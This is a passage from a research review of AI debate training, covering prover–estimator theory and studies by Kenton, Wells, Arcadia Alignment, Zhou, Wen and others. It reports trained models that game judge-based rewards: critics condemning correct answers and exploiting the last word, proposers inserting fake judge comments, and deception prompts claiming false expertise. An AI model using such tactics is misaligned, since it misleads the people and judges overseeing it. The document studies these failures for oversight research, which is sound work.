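where p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". The estimator receives the negative of this amount. If the estimator gave a claim 0.9, the prover said "too high" and the claim turns out to be false, the prover gains 0.9. If the claim is true, the prover loses 0.1.

In earlier rounds, the rule compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. If the two differ and the prover correctly predicts which is higher, the estimator loses reward.

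Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover therefore can't gain from a flaw it can't locate. It can still earn a smaller reward for an answer that agrees with the estimator's opening probability, but in the prime-number example the estimator can get that probability right with the quick test.

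Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists and needs only somewhat more computation than the prover, as long as each round has few subclaims. The bound on this computation includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The protocol also makes an honest prover's task harder, because an estimator can defeat a sound argument by expressing slight doubt about many of its parts. To prevent this, the proof requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. If two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. A chain of ten claims that must all be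 true has a ρ of 10, because an error in any one of them overturns the conclusion.

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Six rounds would take about 4,000 debates for the drug example and a million for the ten-claim chain. The protocol also rejects a true answer if the prover can support it only with unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen's group accepts this for the sake of safety, and suggests that debaters could instead supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, whereas most of the training experiments use mathematics or programming, where one wrong step can ruin an answer.

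The original proof had an error in its definition of stability, which three additional authors found and corrected in a revision dated July 2026. The guarantee covers average rewards, so the verdict on any one question may still be wrong. It also applies only once the players have reached an equilibrium, in which the prover has chosen its best strategy given that the estimator will respond as well as it can, and it doesn't show that training would reach that equilibrium.

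### An attempt to train the game

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models as both players, the prover and the estimator. They used QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset from Radhakrishnan's experiments. The players were separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used versions with 3 and 8 billion. A stronger model replaced the human judge.

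After every round of data collection, the estimator learned from its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave and the truth. The prover learned by GRPO after every fifth round, but neither improved consistently.

| Assumption in the theory | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | Its errors fluctuated, and its accuracy stayed around 60% |
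| Small doubts about subclaims don't overturn the answer | Subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
| Each player responds well to the other | The prover barely changed, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero |
| The judge's verdicts on simple claims are reliable | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In one transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the last subclaim had little to do with the one before it, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, although it could read the passage.

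Guan and Hou conclude that the cause is a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not just a lack of scale. Their experiment gives only weak support for this. The main run had at most 100 rounds and updated the prover once every five, so the prover had about 20 updates, and a penalty discouraged it from moving far from the original model. Such a prover might hardly change in any game. The models were also small, the debates were shallow, and the researchers didn't test obfuscated arguments. They did show that the assumptions can fail together, because incoherent subclaims are hard to judge, which makes the rewards noisy and leaves both players with little to learn from.

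### Training debaters to use hidden stories

An earlier experiment had more success with a simpler game. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also used QuALITY, but they hid the story from the judge, as Radhakrishnan and Khan's group did. Two debaters each gave two speeches arguing for an assigned answer. For comparison, the researchers trained a consultant to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. The debaters and the consultant all began as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers had first trained to imitate debates by people and GPT-4.

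The next stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side and continued the debate from each. The researchers then compared the judge's final confidence in that side between the two continuations. In their version of DPO, a larger difference set a stronger target preference. If one speech led to a confidence of 0.70 and the other to 0.50, the target was a preference of about 80% for the better speech. For confidences of 0.52 and 0.50, it was about 54%.

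The fully trained debater beat the version it started from in 82.5% of debates. When it debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with two copies of the starting version. Training also made the consultant more persuasive. By the end, the judge sided with it about half the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate. The researchers assigned the sides, so neither reward favoured choosing the right answer, and they didn't measure whether the debater's own answers improved.

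To find out why debate helped the judge more, Arnesen and colleagues tried other ways of presenting the consultant's speeches. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| A consultant's speeches for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Speeches for each answer separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Both sets of speeches together | 75% |
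| A debate | 77% |

They give three reasons for debate's advantage, which roughly match the steps in the table. First, the judge can use evidence for both answers, which helps when one side's evidence is much better. Second, reading both cases together lets the judge compare them directly. Third, training against an opponent discourages the model from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

Seven of the nine points between the top and bottom rows come from showing the judge both sides. That gain needs no opponent during training, because the same consultant wrote all the speeches in the first three rows. The other two points are the most that responding to an opponent, or training against one, could have added to the average. In its one-speech experiments, NYU's Alignment Research Group had found no significant difference between debate and two independent speeches shown together.

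The evidence that opponents improve training comes more from how the models changed. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants quoted about 70% fewer, although this change was barely statistically significant. Nearly all the quotations in their second speech repeated ones from their first. Debaters' win rates with the judge they had trained with and with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned probably worked only on the judge they had trained with.

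Rebutting the other side had little visible effect. Verdicts were as accurate when each side gave one speech, written without seeing the opponent's, as when each side gave two. An opponent may therefore have helped mainly because its evidence made an unsupported speech look weak by comparison.

### Choosing answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and a single run makes it hard to separate the opponent's effect from the effects of many other choices. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute called best-of-N selection, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A model writes many responses to a question, and the researchers pick the one that scores highest. Picking from larger samples imitates stronger training because it favours high-scoring responses more strongly.

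In a hypothetical example with a critic, the model writes three solutions to a problem and two critiques of each, and the judge gives the probability that each solution is correct.

| Invented solution | Judge alone | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average of the two | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.475 | 0.20 |
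| Wrong and sloppy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the confident wrong solution scores highest. Averaging each solution's scores over the critiques represents a static critic, and it puts the right solution first. Using each solution's score under its most damaging critique represents a critic that has learned to win. This lowers the scores but doesn't change the ranking. The stronger critic would have changed the ranking if the confident solution had scored 0.80 and 0.50. Its average would then be 0.65, above the right solution's 0.625, but its lowest score would still be below the right solution's lowest score.

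The researchers can adjust how strongly they select. With best-of-2, they draw two of the three solutions at random, allowing repeats, and keep the better one. They end up with the top solution 5 times in 9, compared with about 98% of the time for best-of-10. They can also select more strongly for the proposer and the critic separately, which is hard to do in training.

Arcadia Alignment applied this to 28 questions: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The researchers mostly chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 5% to 60% of the time. In the main experiment, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. That came to about 52,500 responses and $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged with a one-word answer,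 and the researchers used its probability of answering "yes" as the score.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles, but accuracy on the programming problems fell as the judge's approval rose. Adding a prompted critic generally improved the accuracy of the selected solutions. Debate also did better than giving the proposer more thinking tokens on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

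Choosing the strongest of ten critiques made almost no difference on average compared with leaving the critic unoptimised. This held across several debaters and judges, on 30 randomly selected questions that Sonnet sometimes got wrong, and on the programming problems when the judge could reason before answering. But the study could easily have missed a small benefit, and estimates become noisier as selection relies on fewer of the sampled critiques. Arcadia says its results don't settle whether improving the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

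The average also hides differences between problems. Stronger selection of critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, apparently because it made the critic better at working out a failing case. It hurt on another problem, where even the selected critic couldn't find a case that worked.

In one success, a program used a wrong formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique used the example of a tree with three points in a line, starting in the middle. It incorrectly gave the average as 6, which matched the formula, and the judge gave the program a 0.59 chance of being right. A stronger critique used the same tree but gave the average as 4, not the formula's 6, and the judge's probability fell to zero. The formula does fail on this tree, but the true average is 5 (one move to reach an end, then an average of four to reach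 the other), and the judge didn't catch the stronger critique's mistake.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Arcadia's results suggest that a static critic provides most of the benefit. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, in which a static critic was no better than having no opponent. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

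| | Arcadia Alignment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the proposer improves | Selection from existing solutions | Repeated updates to its weights |
| Tasks | Programming, grid puzzles and Lean | Competition mathematics |
| Usual judge | Answers with one word | Reasons before voting |
| Static critic compared with none | Usually better | Similar or worse |
| Improved critic compared with a static one | No detectable difference | Better |

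The most obvious explanation is that training gives the proposer more chance to adapt than selection does. Selection can only pick from solutions the original model would have written, but over many updates a proposer can learn new errors that the same critic misses across many questions. Arcadia Alignment raises the similar possibility that improving the critic may help only once the proposer has started to exploit the prompted critic. In some of its tests, accuracy was starting to level off or fall under the strongest selection.

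Averaging may also matter. Arcadia scores a solution against its static critic by averaging the judge's response to as many as 50 critiques, which makes the score much less noisy. According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia's post, averaging helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging critique mattered little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. In the standard debate training by Kenton's group, each sampled solution was paired with only one critique. If the group's static-critic runs worked the same way, their rewards would have been much noisier than Arcadia's, because an average of 50 independent scores varies only about a seventh as much as a single score.

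As in Elasky's experiments, a static critic may help only if it spots wrong answers better than the judge can. Sonnet 4.6 was stronger than Arcadia's judge, which had no chance to reason in most tests. The standard judge in the training study could reason at length and initially solved the problems slightly better than the model being trained. Kenton's group describes its static critics only as frozen models available through an API, so readers can't tell whether they were better than the judge, or by how much.

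Both sides of the disagreement have limited evidence. Kenton and colleagues mention the static critics in one sentence, together with runs that allowed draws, and give no accuracy figures, which is too little to support their conclusion that the critic has to learn too. Arcadia's study covers few questions and involves no training. They could both be right if a static critic helps early in training and fails later. To test this, researchers could train a proposer against a static critic, averaging over several critiques of each solution, and check whether accuracy rises and then falls as the proposer learns to beat the critic.

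### When does a rebuttal help?

Kenton's group also tried letting the proposer reply to the critic. Preliminary runs showed no benefit with the standard judge, but the rebuttal helped with the weakened judge, which had little room to reason. Both answer accuracy and the judge's reliability held up best in debates with a rebuttal, less well in debates without one and worst in persuasion-only training. With a rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the standard judge.

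This happened even though adding the rebuttal reduced the share of training spent on the opening solution. Training split each batch evenly among the turns, so about a third of each batch went to opening solutions, compared with half in debates without a rebuttal. The result still needs repeating, since Kenton and colleagues describe repeat runs only for their main comparison.

The weakened judge probably needed the proposer's reply because the critic, which often made up quotations and errors, fooled it easily. When the proposer could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. But the proposer also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, so some of the improvement may have come from cancelling the critic's influence instead of correcting its claims.

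Arcadia Alignment's usual judge was weak in a similar way, because it had to answer in one word without reasoning. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean, where the proposer won more often but was right less often. As with the critic, choosing the best of several rebuttals made little difference on average.

These gains don't necessarily conflict with the results from Arnesen's and Elasky's groups, where rebuttals had little effect on the judge's accuracy. Arcadia and Kenton's group measured whether the proposer's answers improved. A reply can help improve them by defending correct solutions against false objections, even if the judge is wrong about as often overall.

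The fall on Lean may have to do with what the judge can check. It can follow a program on a small input or compare the cells of a grid, but it can't run Lean. When the critic says a proof uses a theorem missing from the library and the proposer replies that it exists, the judge has to rely on memory. Arcadia also told the proposer never to concede, so every wrong proof came with a confident defence.

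## When does a model learn to win without being right?

In Arcadia's Lean tests, rebuttals won the proposer more verdicts even though more of its proofs were wrong. Any reward based on a judge's verdict allows this, because a mistaken vote earns as much as a deserved one. Suppose a proposer is right 75% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its average reward is

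0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.775

Answering ten more questions in every hundred correctly would raise this to 0.825, and so would making the wrong answers convincing enough for the judge to accept 60% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to learn.

The critic's average reward is 0.225. It can raise this by getting the judge to reject more wrong answers, which is the purpose of debate, or to reject more right ones. A one-point drop in the acceptance rate for right answers raises the critic's average reward three times as much as the same drop for wrong answers, because there are three times as many right answers. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, it raises the reward nine times as much.

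The critic has a stronger incentive than the proposer to win without being right. A proposer can win honestly by finding the right answer. A critic facing a correct solution can win only if the judge makes a mistake, and it faces more correct solutions as the proposer improves.

### A critic that defeats correct answers

Wells and others trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026, at about the same time as Kenton and colleagues, who discuss the experiment in their own study. Wells's group used Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, as both proposer and critic, and drew questions from the harder levels of the MATH dataset. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model that stayed fixed throughout.

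The group compared four kinds of training. Two of them, answer-correctness training and persuasion-only training, had no critic. The other two were debates. In the shorter debate, the critic responded once to the proposer's solution. In the longer one, the proposer then replied, and the critic responded a final time.

Accuracy on held-out questions rose under all four training methods. Both kinds of debate produced more accurate proposers than persuasion-only training, but less accurate ones than answer-correctness training. When the group used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the four methods no longer differed clearly. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

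The judge became less accurate even as the proposer's answers improved. In the longer debate with the Llama judge, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they contained an error. In the longer debate, it also exploited its final turn, which the proposer could not answer. The weaker judge seemed unable to resist these tactics.

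The group blames the game's design, in which the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would solve the problem or just lead the critic to subtler tricks.

The plotted results come from a single random seed, so the order of the four methods could change if the group retrained the models. The group says its other experiments were consistent with these, but it had not yet done a larger analysis. It also spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the persuasion-only prompt, which could have favoured debate. Repeats would be fairly cheap, since the group estimates that running four set-ups three times each would cost about $3,000.

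Kenton and colleagues also object that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems before training, which they think is why Wells's group limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning to solve problems it could already solve, but in fewer tokens. The evidence for the critic's behaviour is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the methods, because the behaviour appeared with both judges and Kenton's group had similar trouble with its own critics.

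### How accuracy can rise while judging gets worse

A judge that rejects most correct answers seems useless for training. But what trains the proposer is how far a response's score lies above or below the group average. If an unfair critique lowers every score by the same amount c, a response that would have scored r scores r − c, and the group average falls from m to m − c. The difference is

(r − c) − (m − c) = r − m

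so the penalty cancels. The spread of the scores doesn't change either, which means that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes no difference.

The table shows an invented group of four responses. Each cell gives the judge's score, with its distance from the group average in parentheses. Scores can't fall below zero.

| Response (invented) | Before the critique | All lose 0.35 | Detailed lose 0.45, terse lose 0.05 | All lose up to 0.75 |
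|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and detailed | 0.80 (+0.20) | 0.45 (+0.20) | 0.35 (0.00) | 0.05 (+0.04) |
| Right and terse | 0.70 (+0.10) | 0.35 (+0.10) | 0.65 (+0.30) | 0.00 (−0.01) |
| Wrong and detailed | 0.45 (−0.15) | 0.10 (−0.15) | 0.00 (−0.35) | 0.00 (−0.01) |
| Wrong and terse | 0.45 (−0.15) | 0.10 (−0.15) | 0.40 (+0.05) | 0.00 (−0.01) |
| Group average | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

Here, a score above 0.50 counts as acceptance. Before the critique, the judge accepts both right responses and rejects both wrong ones, so its accuracy is 100%. After the critique lowers every score by 0.35, the judge rejects all four responses and its accuracy falls to 50%. But the numbers in parentheses stay the same, so the proposer learns exactly what it would have learned from the original, more accurate judgments.

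The penalty no longer cancels if it depends on style. Suppose the critic finds more to attack in a detailed solution, so detailed responses lose 0.45 and terse ones lose 0.05. The terse wrong response now scores above average, and training makes it more likely. The detailed right response, which had the highest score before the critique, gets no reinforcement. The proposer learns to leave out details that the critic could attack and a reader could check.

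Cancellation also fails when scores reach zero. In the last column, the critique reduces the scores of three of the four responses to zero. This leaves the terse right response tied with the wrong ones, and dividing by the standard deviation can't separate equal scores.

This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic. The experiment by Wells's group didn't test it, but it fits what they saw. They subtracted the average separately for proposers and critics, and noted that the proposer still had a reason to give its best solution even when the judge would probably reject it. In a real debate, each solution receives its own critique, so the penalties would vary. If that variation were unrelated to correctness or style, it would only add noise. Researchers could test the explanation by tracking the difference between the judge's average scores for right and wrong solutions to the same question.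 If the explanation is correct, that difference should persist while the judge accepts a smaller share of correct solutions.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about debates on code and logic, argues that accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most in a reward, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. On that view, a critic that makes the judge harsher does limited damage. The invented scores suggest that harshness is harmless only while right answers still score higher than wrong ones. The post also recommends checking whether a judge responds to a critique by verifying the answer or just takes the critic's word for it, as the Llama judge seems to have done.

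### Limiting what the critic can say

If the proposer scores near zero on almost every problem, it has few differences in score to learn from. This happened in preliminary runs that Kenton's group did without a word limit, where the critic won on almost every problem.

In the main runs, the group reduced the critic's reward in proportion to the number of words over its limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the takeover. But at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes came to dominate, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The study reports no higher limits, so it doesn't show how close 150 words is to the point where training breaks down.

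The limit also restricts useful criticism. In 50 words, a critic can point out a wrong sign, but it would struggle to show why a proof that considers several cases has missed one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that longer explanations could plausibly help the judge. But they think that, with current models and protocols, a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless restrained. They hope that stronger judges or better protocols will make the limits unnecessary.

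A developer without an answer key would notice a critic that won almost every debate. A critic that won 60% of them would be much harder to assess, since it might be exposing bad answers or defeating good ones. Telling the critic to be honest doesn't rule out the second possibility, since the reward overrode that instruction in the runs by Kenton's group.

### Training for approval

A proposer with no opponent can also learn to exploit a judge. In the persuasion-only runs by Kenton's group, where accuracy eventually declined, the proposer began adding comments to its solutions written as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposers in the main debate runs did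 not do this, though they occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics, using a model's own judgements as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it would still have accepted 65% of the wrong ones at the start and about 92% at the end. Zhou repeated the training with three seeds, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual run.

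Wen, Zhong and colleagues had already reported the same problem with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then trains a language model to score well with it. The researchers applied this method to QuALITY's reading questions, using two different reward models. They also trained a model on programming problems, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests. This reward stood in for human evaluators, who tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

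Wen's group then gave 35 people three minutes to check each reading answer, and ten computer science and engineering students ten minutes to check each program. Training raised the share of reading answers that people approved by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points under the two reward models, and the share of programs by 14.3 points, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the reading reward models and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

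Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that training for correct answers doesn't make errors as convincing as training for approval does.

The evidence from this study is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed its code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings. In the reading task, the reward model wasn't given the story, so it couldn't reward correctness but could still reward plausible-sounding arguments. The software also cut the passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the language model couldn't have found the right answer in the text, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

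Chandna's group corrected one of the experiments and did not find the original effect, but they say they don't question the general claim that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The 2024 study is best read as an early demonstration of what can happen when rewards are given without a way to check the facts, and its figures are not a reliable estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

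### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition alone keeps a persuasive model honest, using simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred. The model could not use either message to respond to the other.

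El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion parameters to imitate the winning messages. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for misrepresentation, disinformation and other problems.

In the social media task, the Qwen model trained with comments beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons, but disinformation rose from 1.66% of messages to 4.79%, or from about 17 messages to 49. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths from a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. In the sales task, the Llama model trained the same way won about 56% of comparisons, while misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou describe this as a 14% rise, but it amounts to only three or four extra messages, which could easily be due to chance.

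The results also varied by model and audience, and competition for approval didn't always make messages less truthful. The Llama model got better at winning on social media while its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by biography, training still made the models more persuasive and increased populist rhetoric and misrepresentation. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

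The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou note that real customers may know more than simulated ones and could penalise invented claims, which might reduce the incentive to make them.

Kenton and colleagues tried a similar competition in mathematics. The judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, instead of scoring a single solution. They hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to recognise. In this preliminary experiment, however, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time. The judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Seeing two answers evidently didn't help it in the way a critic can by pointing to a particular mistake.

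### Does persuasion require false claims?

A model could become more persuasive by lying more, or it could become more persuasive for another reason and make more errors as a side effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for the second explanation. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, most of whom discussed a political issue with a model instructed to move them towards a particular position. The researchers measured how far these participants' opinions shifted compared with those of people who had no such conversation.

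To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. As in Arcadia's study, this method selected responses without changing the language model's weights. The method increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points for the Llama models and reduced the share of claims that were accurate by 2.22 points.

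When the researchers used a different method, training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points but persuasiveness didn't change significantly.

The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The models therefore made more than six inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with about one on average.

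But the inaccuracies don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims weren't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model trying to produce as many supporting facts as possible may run out of true ones and continue with false ones, and rewarding it for persuasion doesn't discourage this.

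### How far these results apply to debate

In the audience studies, nobody was assigned to expose false claims. One of El and Zou's models advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. An opponent who had read the description could have pointed this out in one sentence. These results therefore show the problem debate is supposed to solve, but not whether debate solves it. In the political experiments, the researchers also assigned the models' positions, so the models couldn't win by choosing a better-supported one.

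The results apply more directly to the critic than to the proposer. The critic spoke last both in the main debate runs by Kenton's group, where the judge voted straight after reading the critique, and in the longer debates run by Wells's group. Because nobody could correct its final claims, the critic was in much the same position as a model trained to persuade an audience without an opponent. Giving the proposer the last reply would transfer this advantage to the proposer. When Kenton's group tried this with a weakened judge, the judge became more reliable, but the proposer turned to more aggressive tactics. Wells's group proposes simultaneous final statements, which would give neither side the last word.

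An answer that makes many claims can also be hard to refute in a short critique. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques but not of the opening solutions. In mathematics, a short critique can be enough, because a single error may invalidate the answer. But an answer to a political or research question may rest on 20 or more claims, and refuting one of them could leave the rest of the case intact. A critic with 150 words would have about seven words for each of 20 claims.

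## Do the gains carry over to new questions and other tasks?

If debate training makes a model better at competition mathematics, the improvement might extend to competition problems the model hasn't seen, to another subject such as physics, or to ordinary use, where someone asks a question and there is no judge to persuade. Success in one of these cases doesn't guarantee success in the others. Kenton and colleagues tested the model on unseen problems by randomly assigning half of their dataset to training and half to validation, so the validation problems were very similar to the training problems. They left other subjects to future work.

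A common measure of how well learning carries over is the train-test gap, the score on the training questions minus the score on new ones. A large gap means that much of what the model learned works only on the training questions. Two studies found smaller gaps when researchers rewarded models for persuading a judge than when they rewarded them for truth or correctness. Persuasion may have taught the models more general reasoning, but it may also have taught them tricks that fool the judge on new questions too.

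### Selecting debate prompts for persuasion or truth

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) kept the debate format fixed and changed what counted as success. They evolved the prompts that told debaters how to argue, without updating any model's weights.

The researchers began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including logic, emotional appeal and deception. They told the debater to use statistics in one prompt, that it was God in another, and to invent data in a third. Debaters using these prompts argued assigned sides of QuALITY's reading questions before a judge that couldn't see the story. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the lower-ranked half of each family and had a model write variants of the rest. After 20 generations, they tested the 15 highest-rated prompts on new questions. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 or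 72 billion parameters served as both debaters and judges.

In the persuasion condition, a prompt's rating rose when the judge sided with the debater using it, whether or not that debater's answer was right. In the truth condition, prompts competed as pairs, with one for each side of the question, and a pair's rating rose when the judge chose the right answer.

The table gives the train-test gaps in percentage points. In each condition, the researchers used the same number of questions for selection and for testing.

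| Number of questions | 7B: persuasion / truth | 32B: persuasion / truth | 72B: persuasion / truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.27 / 11.67 | 1.52 / 3.33 | −7.11 / 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77 / 4.67 | −1.92 / 0.00 | −2.27 / −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08 / 4.75 | 0.04 / 2.45 | −0.71 / 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37 / 0.22 | −0.29 / −1.90 | −0.41 / 2.77 |

Persuasion had the smaller gap in 10 of the 12 conditions. *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi's bachelor's thesis on the same experiment, counts eight of these advantages as statistically significant. The study's headline result, a gap 13.94 points smaller, comes from the 7B model with three questions for selection and three for testing. With 100 questions, persuasion was ahead by 0.59 points for the 7B model and 3.18 for the 72B model, but behind by 1.61 for the 32B model.

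A negative gap means the prompts did better on the new questions than on the ones used to select them. Reedi and colleagues count this as better generalisation, but the most likely reason is that the new questions were easier. With only three questions in a set, one hard question can change the result a lot. The confidence intervals probably don't account for this, because the researchers seem to have resampled the 15 prompts but not the questions.

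Selection can also create a gap, even without overfitting in the usual sense. Suppose each of 100 prompts leads the judge to the right answer 60% of the time, and each prompt is tested in one debate on each of three questions. By chance, the judge will be right all three times with about 22 of the prompts. If a researcher keeps those 22, the judge's accuracy with them will fall from 100% to about 60% on new questions, a gap of 40 points. If the researcher selects for something unrelated to accuracy, there will be no gap on average.

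The truth condition selected pairs for the judge's accuracy on the training questions, so it directly rewarded this kind of luck. The persuasion condition selected for wins from both sides, which depend much less on luck. This difference could explain why the gap was largest with three questions, even if persuasion taught no reasoning.

### What does accuracy mean in this study?

Accuracy here means how often the judge chose the correct answer. The researchers didn't measure whether the debaters would have answered the questions correctly themselves. Because the debaters were assigned sides, neither condition rewarded them for choosing a better answer.

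Reedi's group cite overfitting in answer-correctness training as a reason for their study, but their truth condition is a poor stand-in for that kind of training. It gave both members of a pair credit when the judge was right, so the debater defending the wrong answer helped its pair by losing. The truth and persuasion conditions also differed in more than what they rewarded. The truth condition rated prompts in pairs, while the persuasion condition rated them individually, and the model that wrote new prompts was told to make them more truth-seeking in the first condition and more persuasive in the second.

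The two columns for each model may not measure the same thing. Reedi defines the gap as a difference in accuracy, but describes the final tests as producing win rates for persuasion and accuracy scores for truth. If 15 prompts all debate one another, every debate has one winner and one loser, so their average win rate is 50% on any set of questions, and the gap would be zero however well the prompts generalised. The published persuasion gaps are mostly small but not exactly zero, so they can't all come from that calculation. Still, a comparison of win rates with accuracy scores would be weak evidence of which condition generalised better.

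Performance on new questions matters more than the gap, and Reedi and colleagues report that selecting prompts for persuasion often matched or beat selecting them for truth there. If that holds up, selecting prompts without an answer key can help a judge as much as selecting them with one, at least when the judge can't see the text. In the 7B condition with ten questions, prompts with higher persuasion ratings also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions (correlation 0.892). Part of that correlation may come from one of the seven prompt families, in which the researchers deliberately selected for bad arguing by keeping the prompts that lost.

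Some of the winning prompts were dishonest. In the 7B run with 100 questions, the logic family led for most of the run, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. An evolved deception prompt told the debater to claim unmatched expertise and broad support among experts. A debater can make those claims about almost any question, and a judge who has never seen the story can't easily check them.

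### Rewards from a judge and rewards for correctness

Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when they updated a model's weights. The gap between reward on training problems and reward on validation problems was much larger for answer-correctness training than for persuasion-only or debate training.

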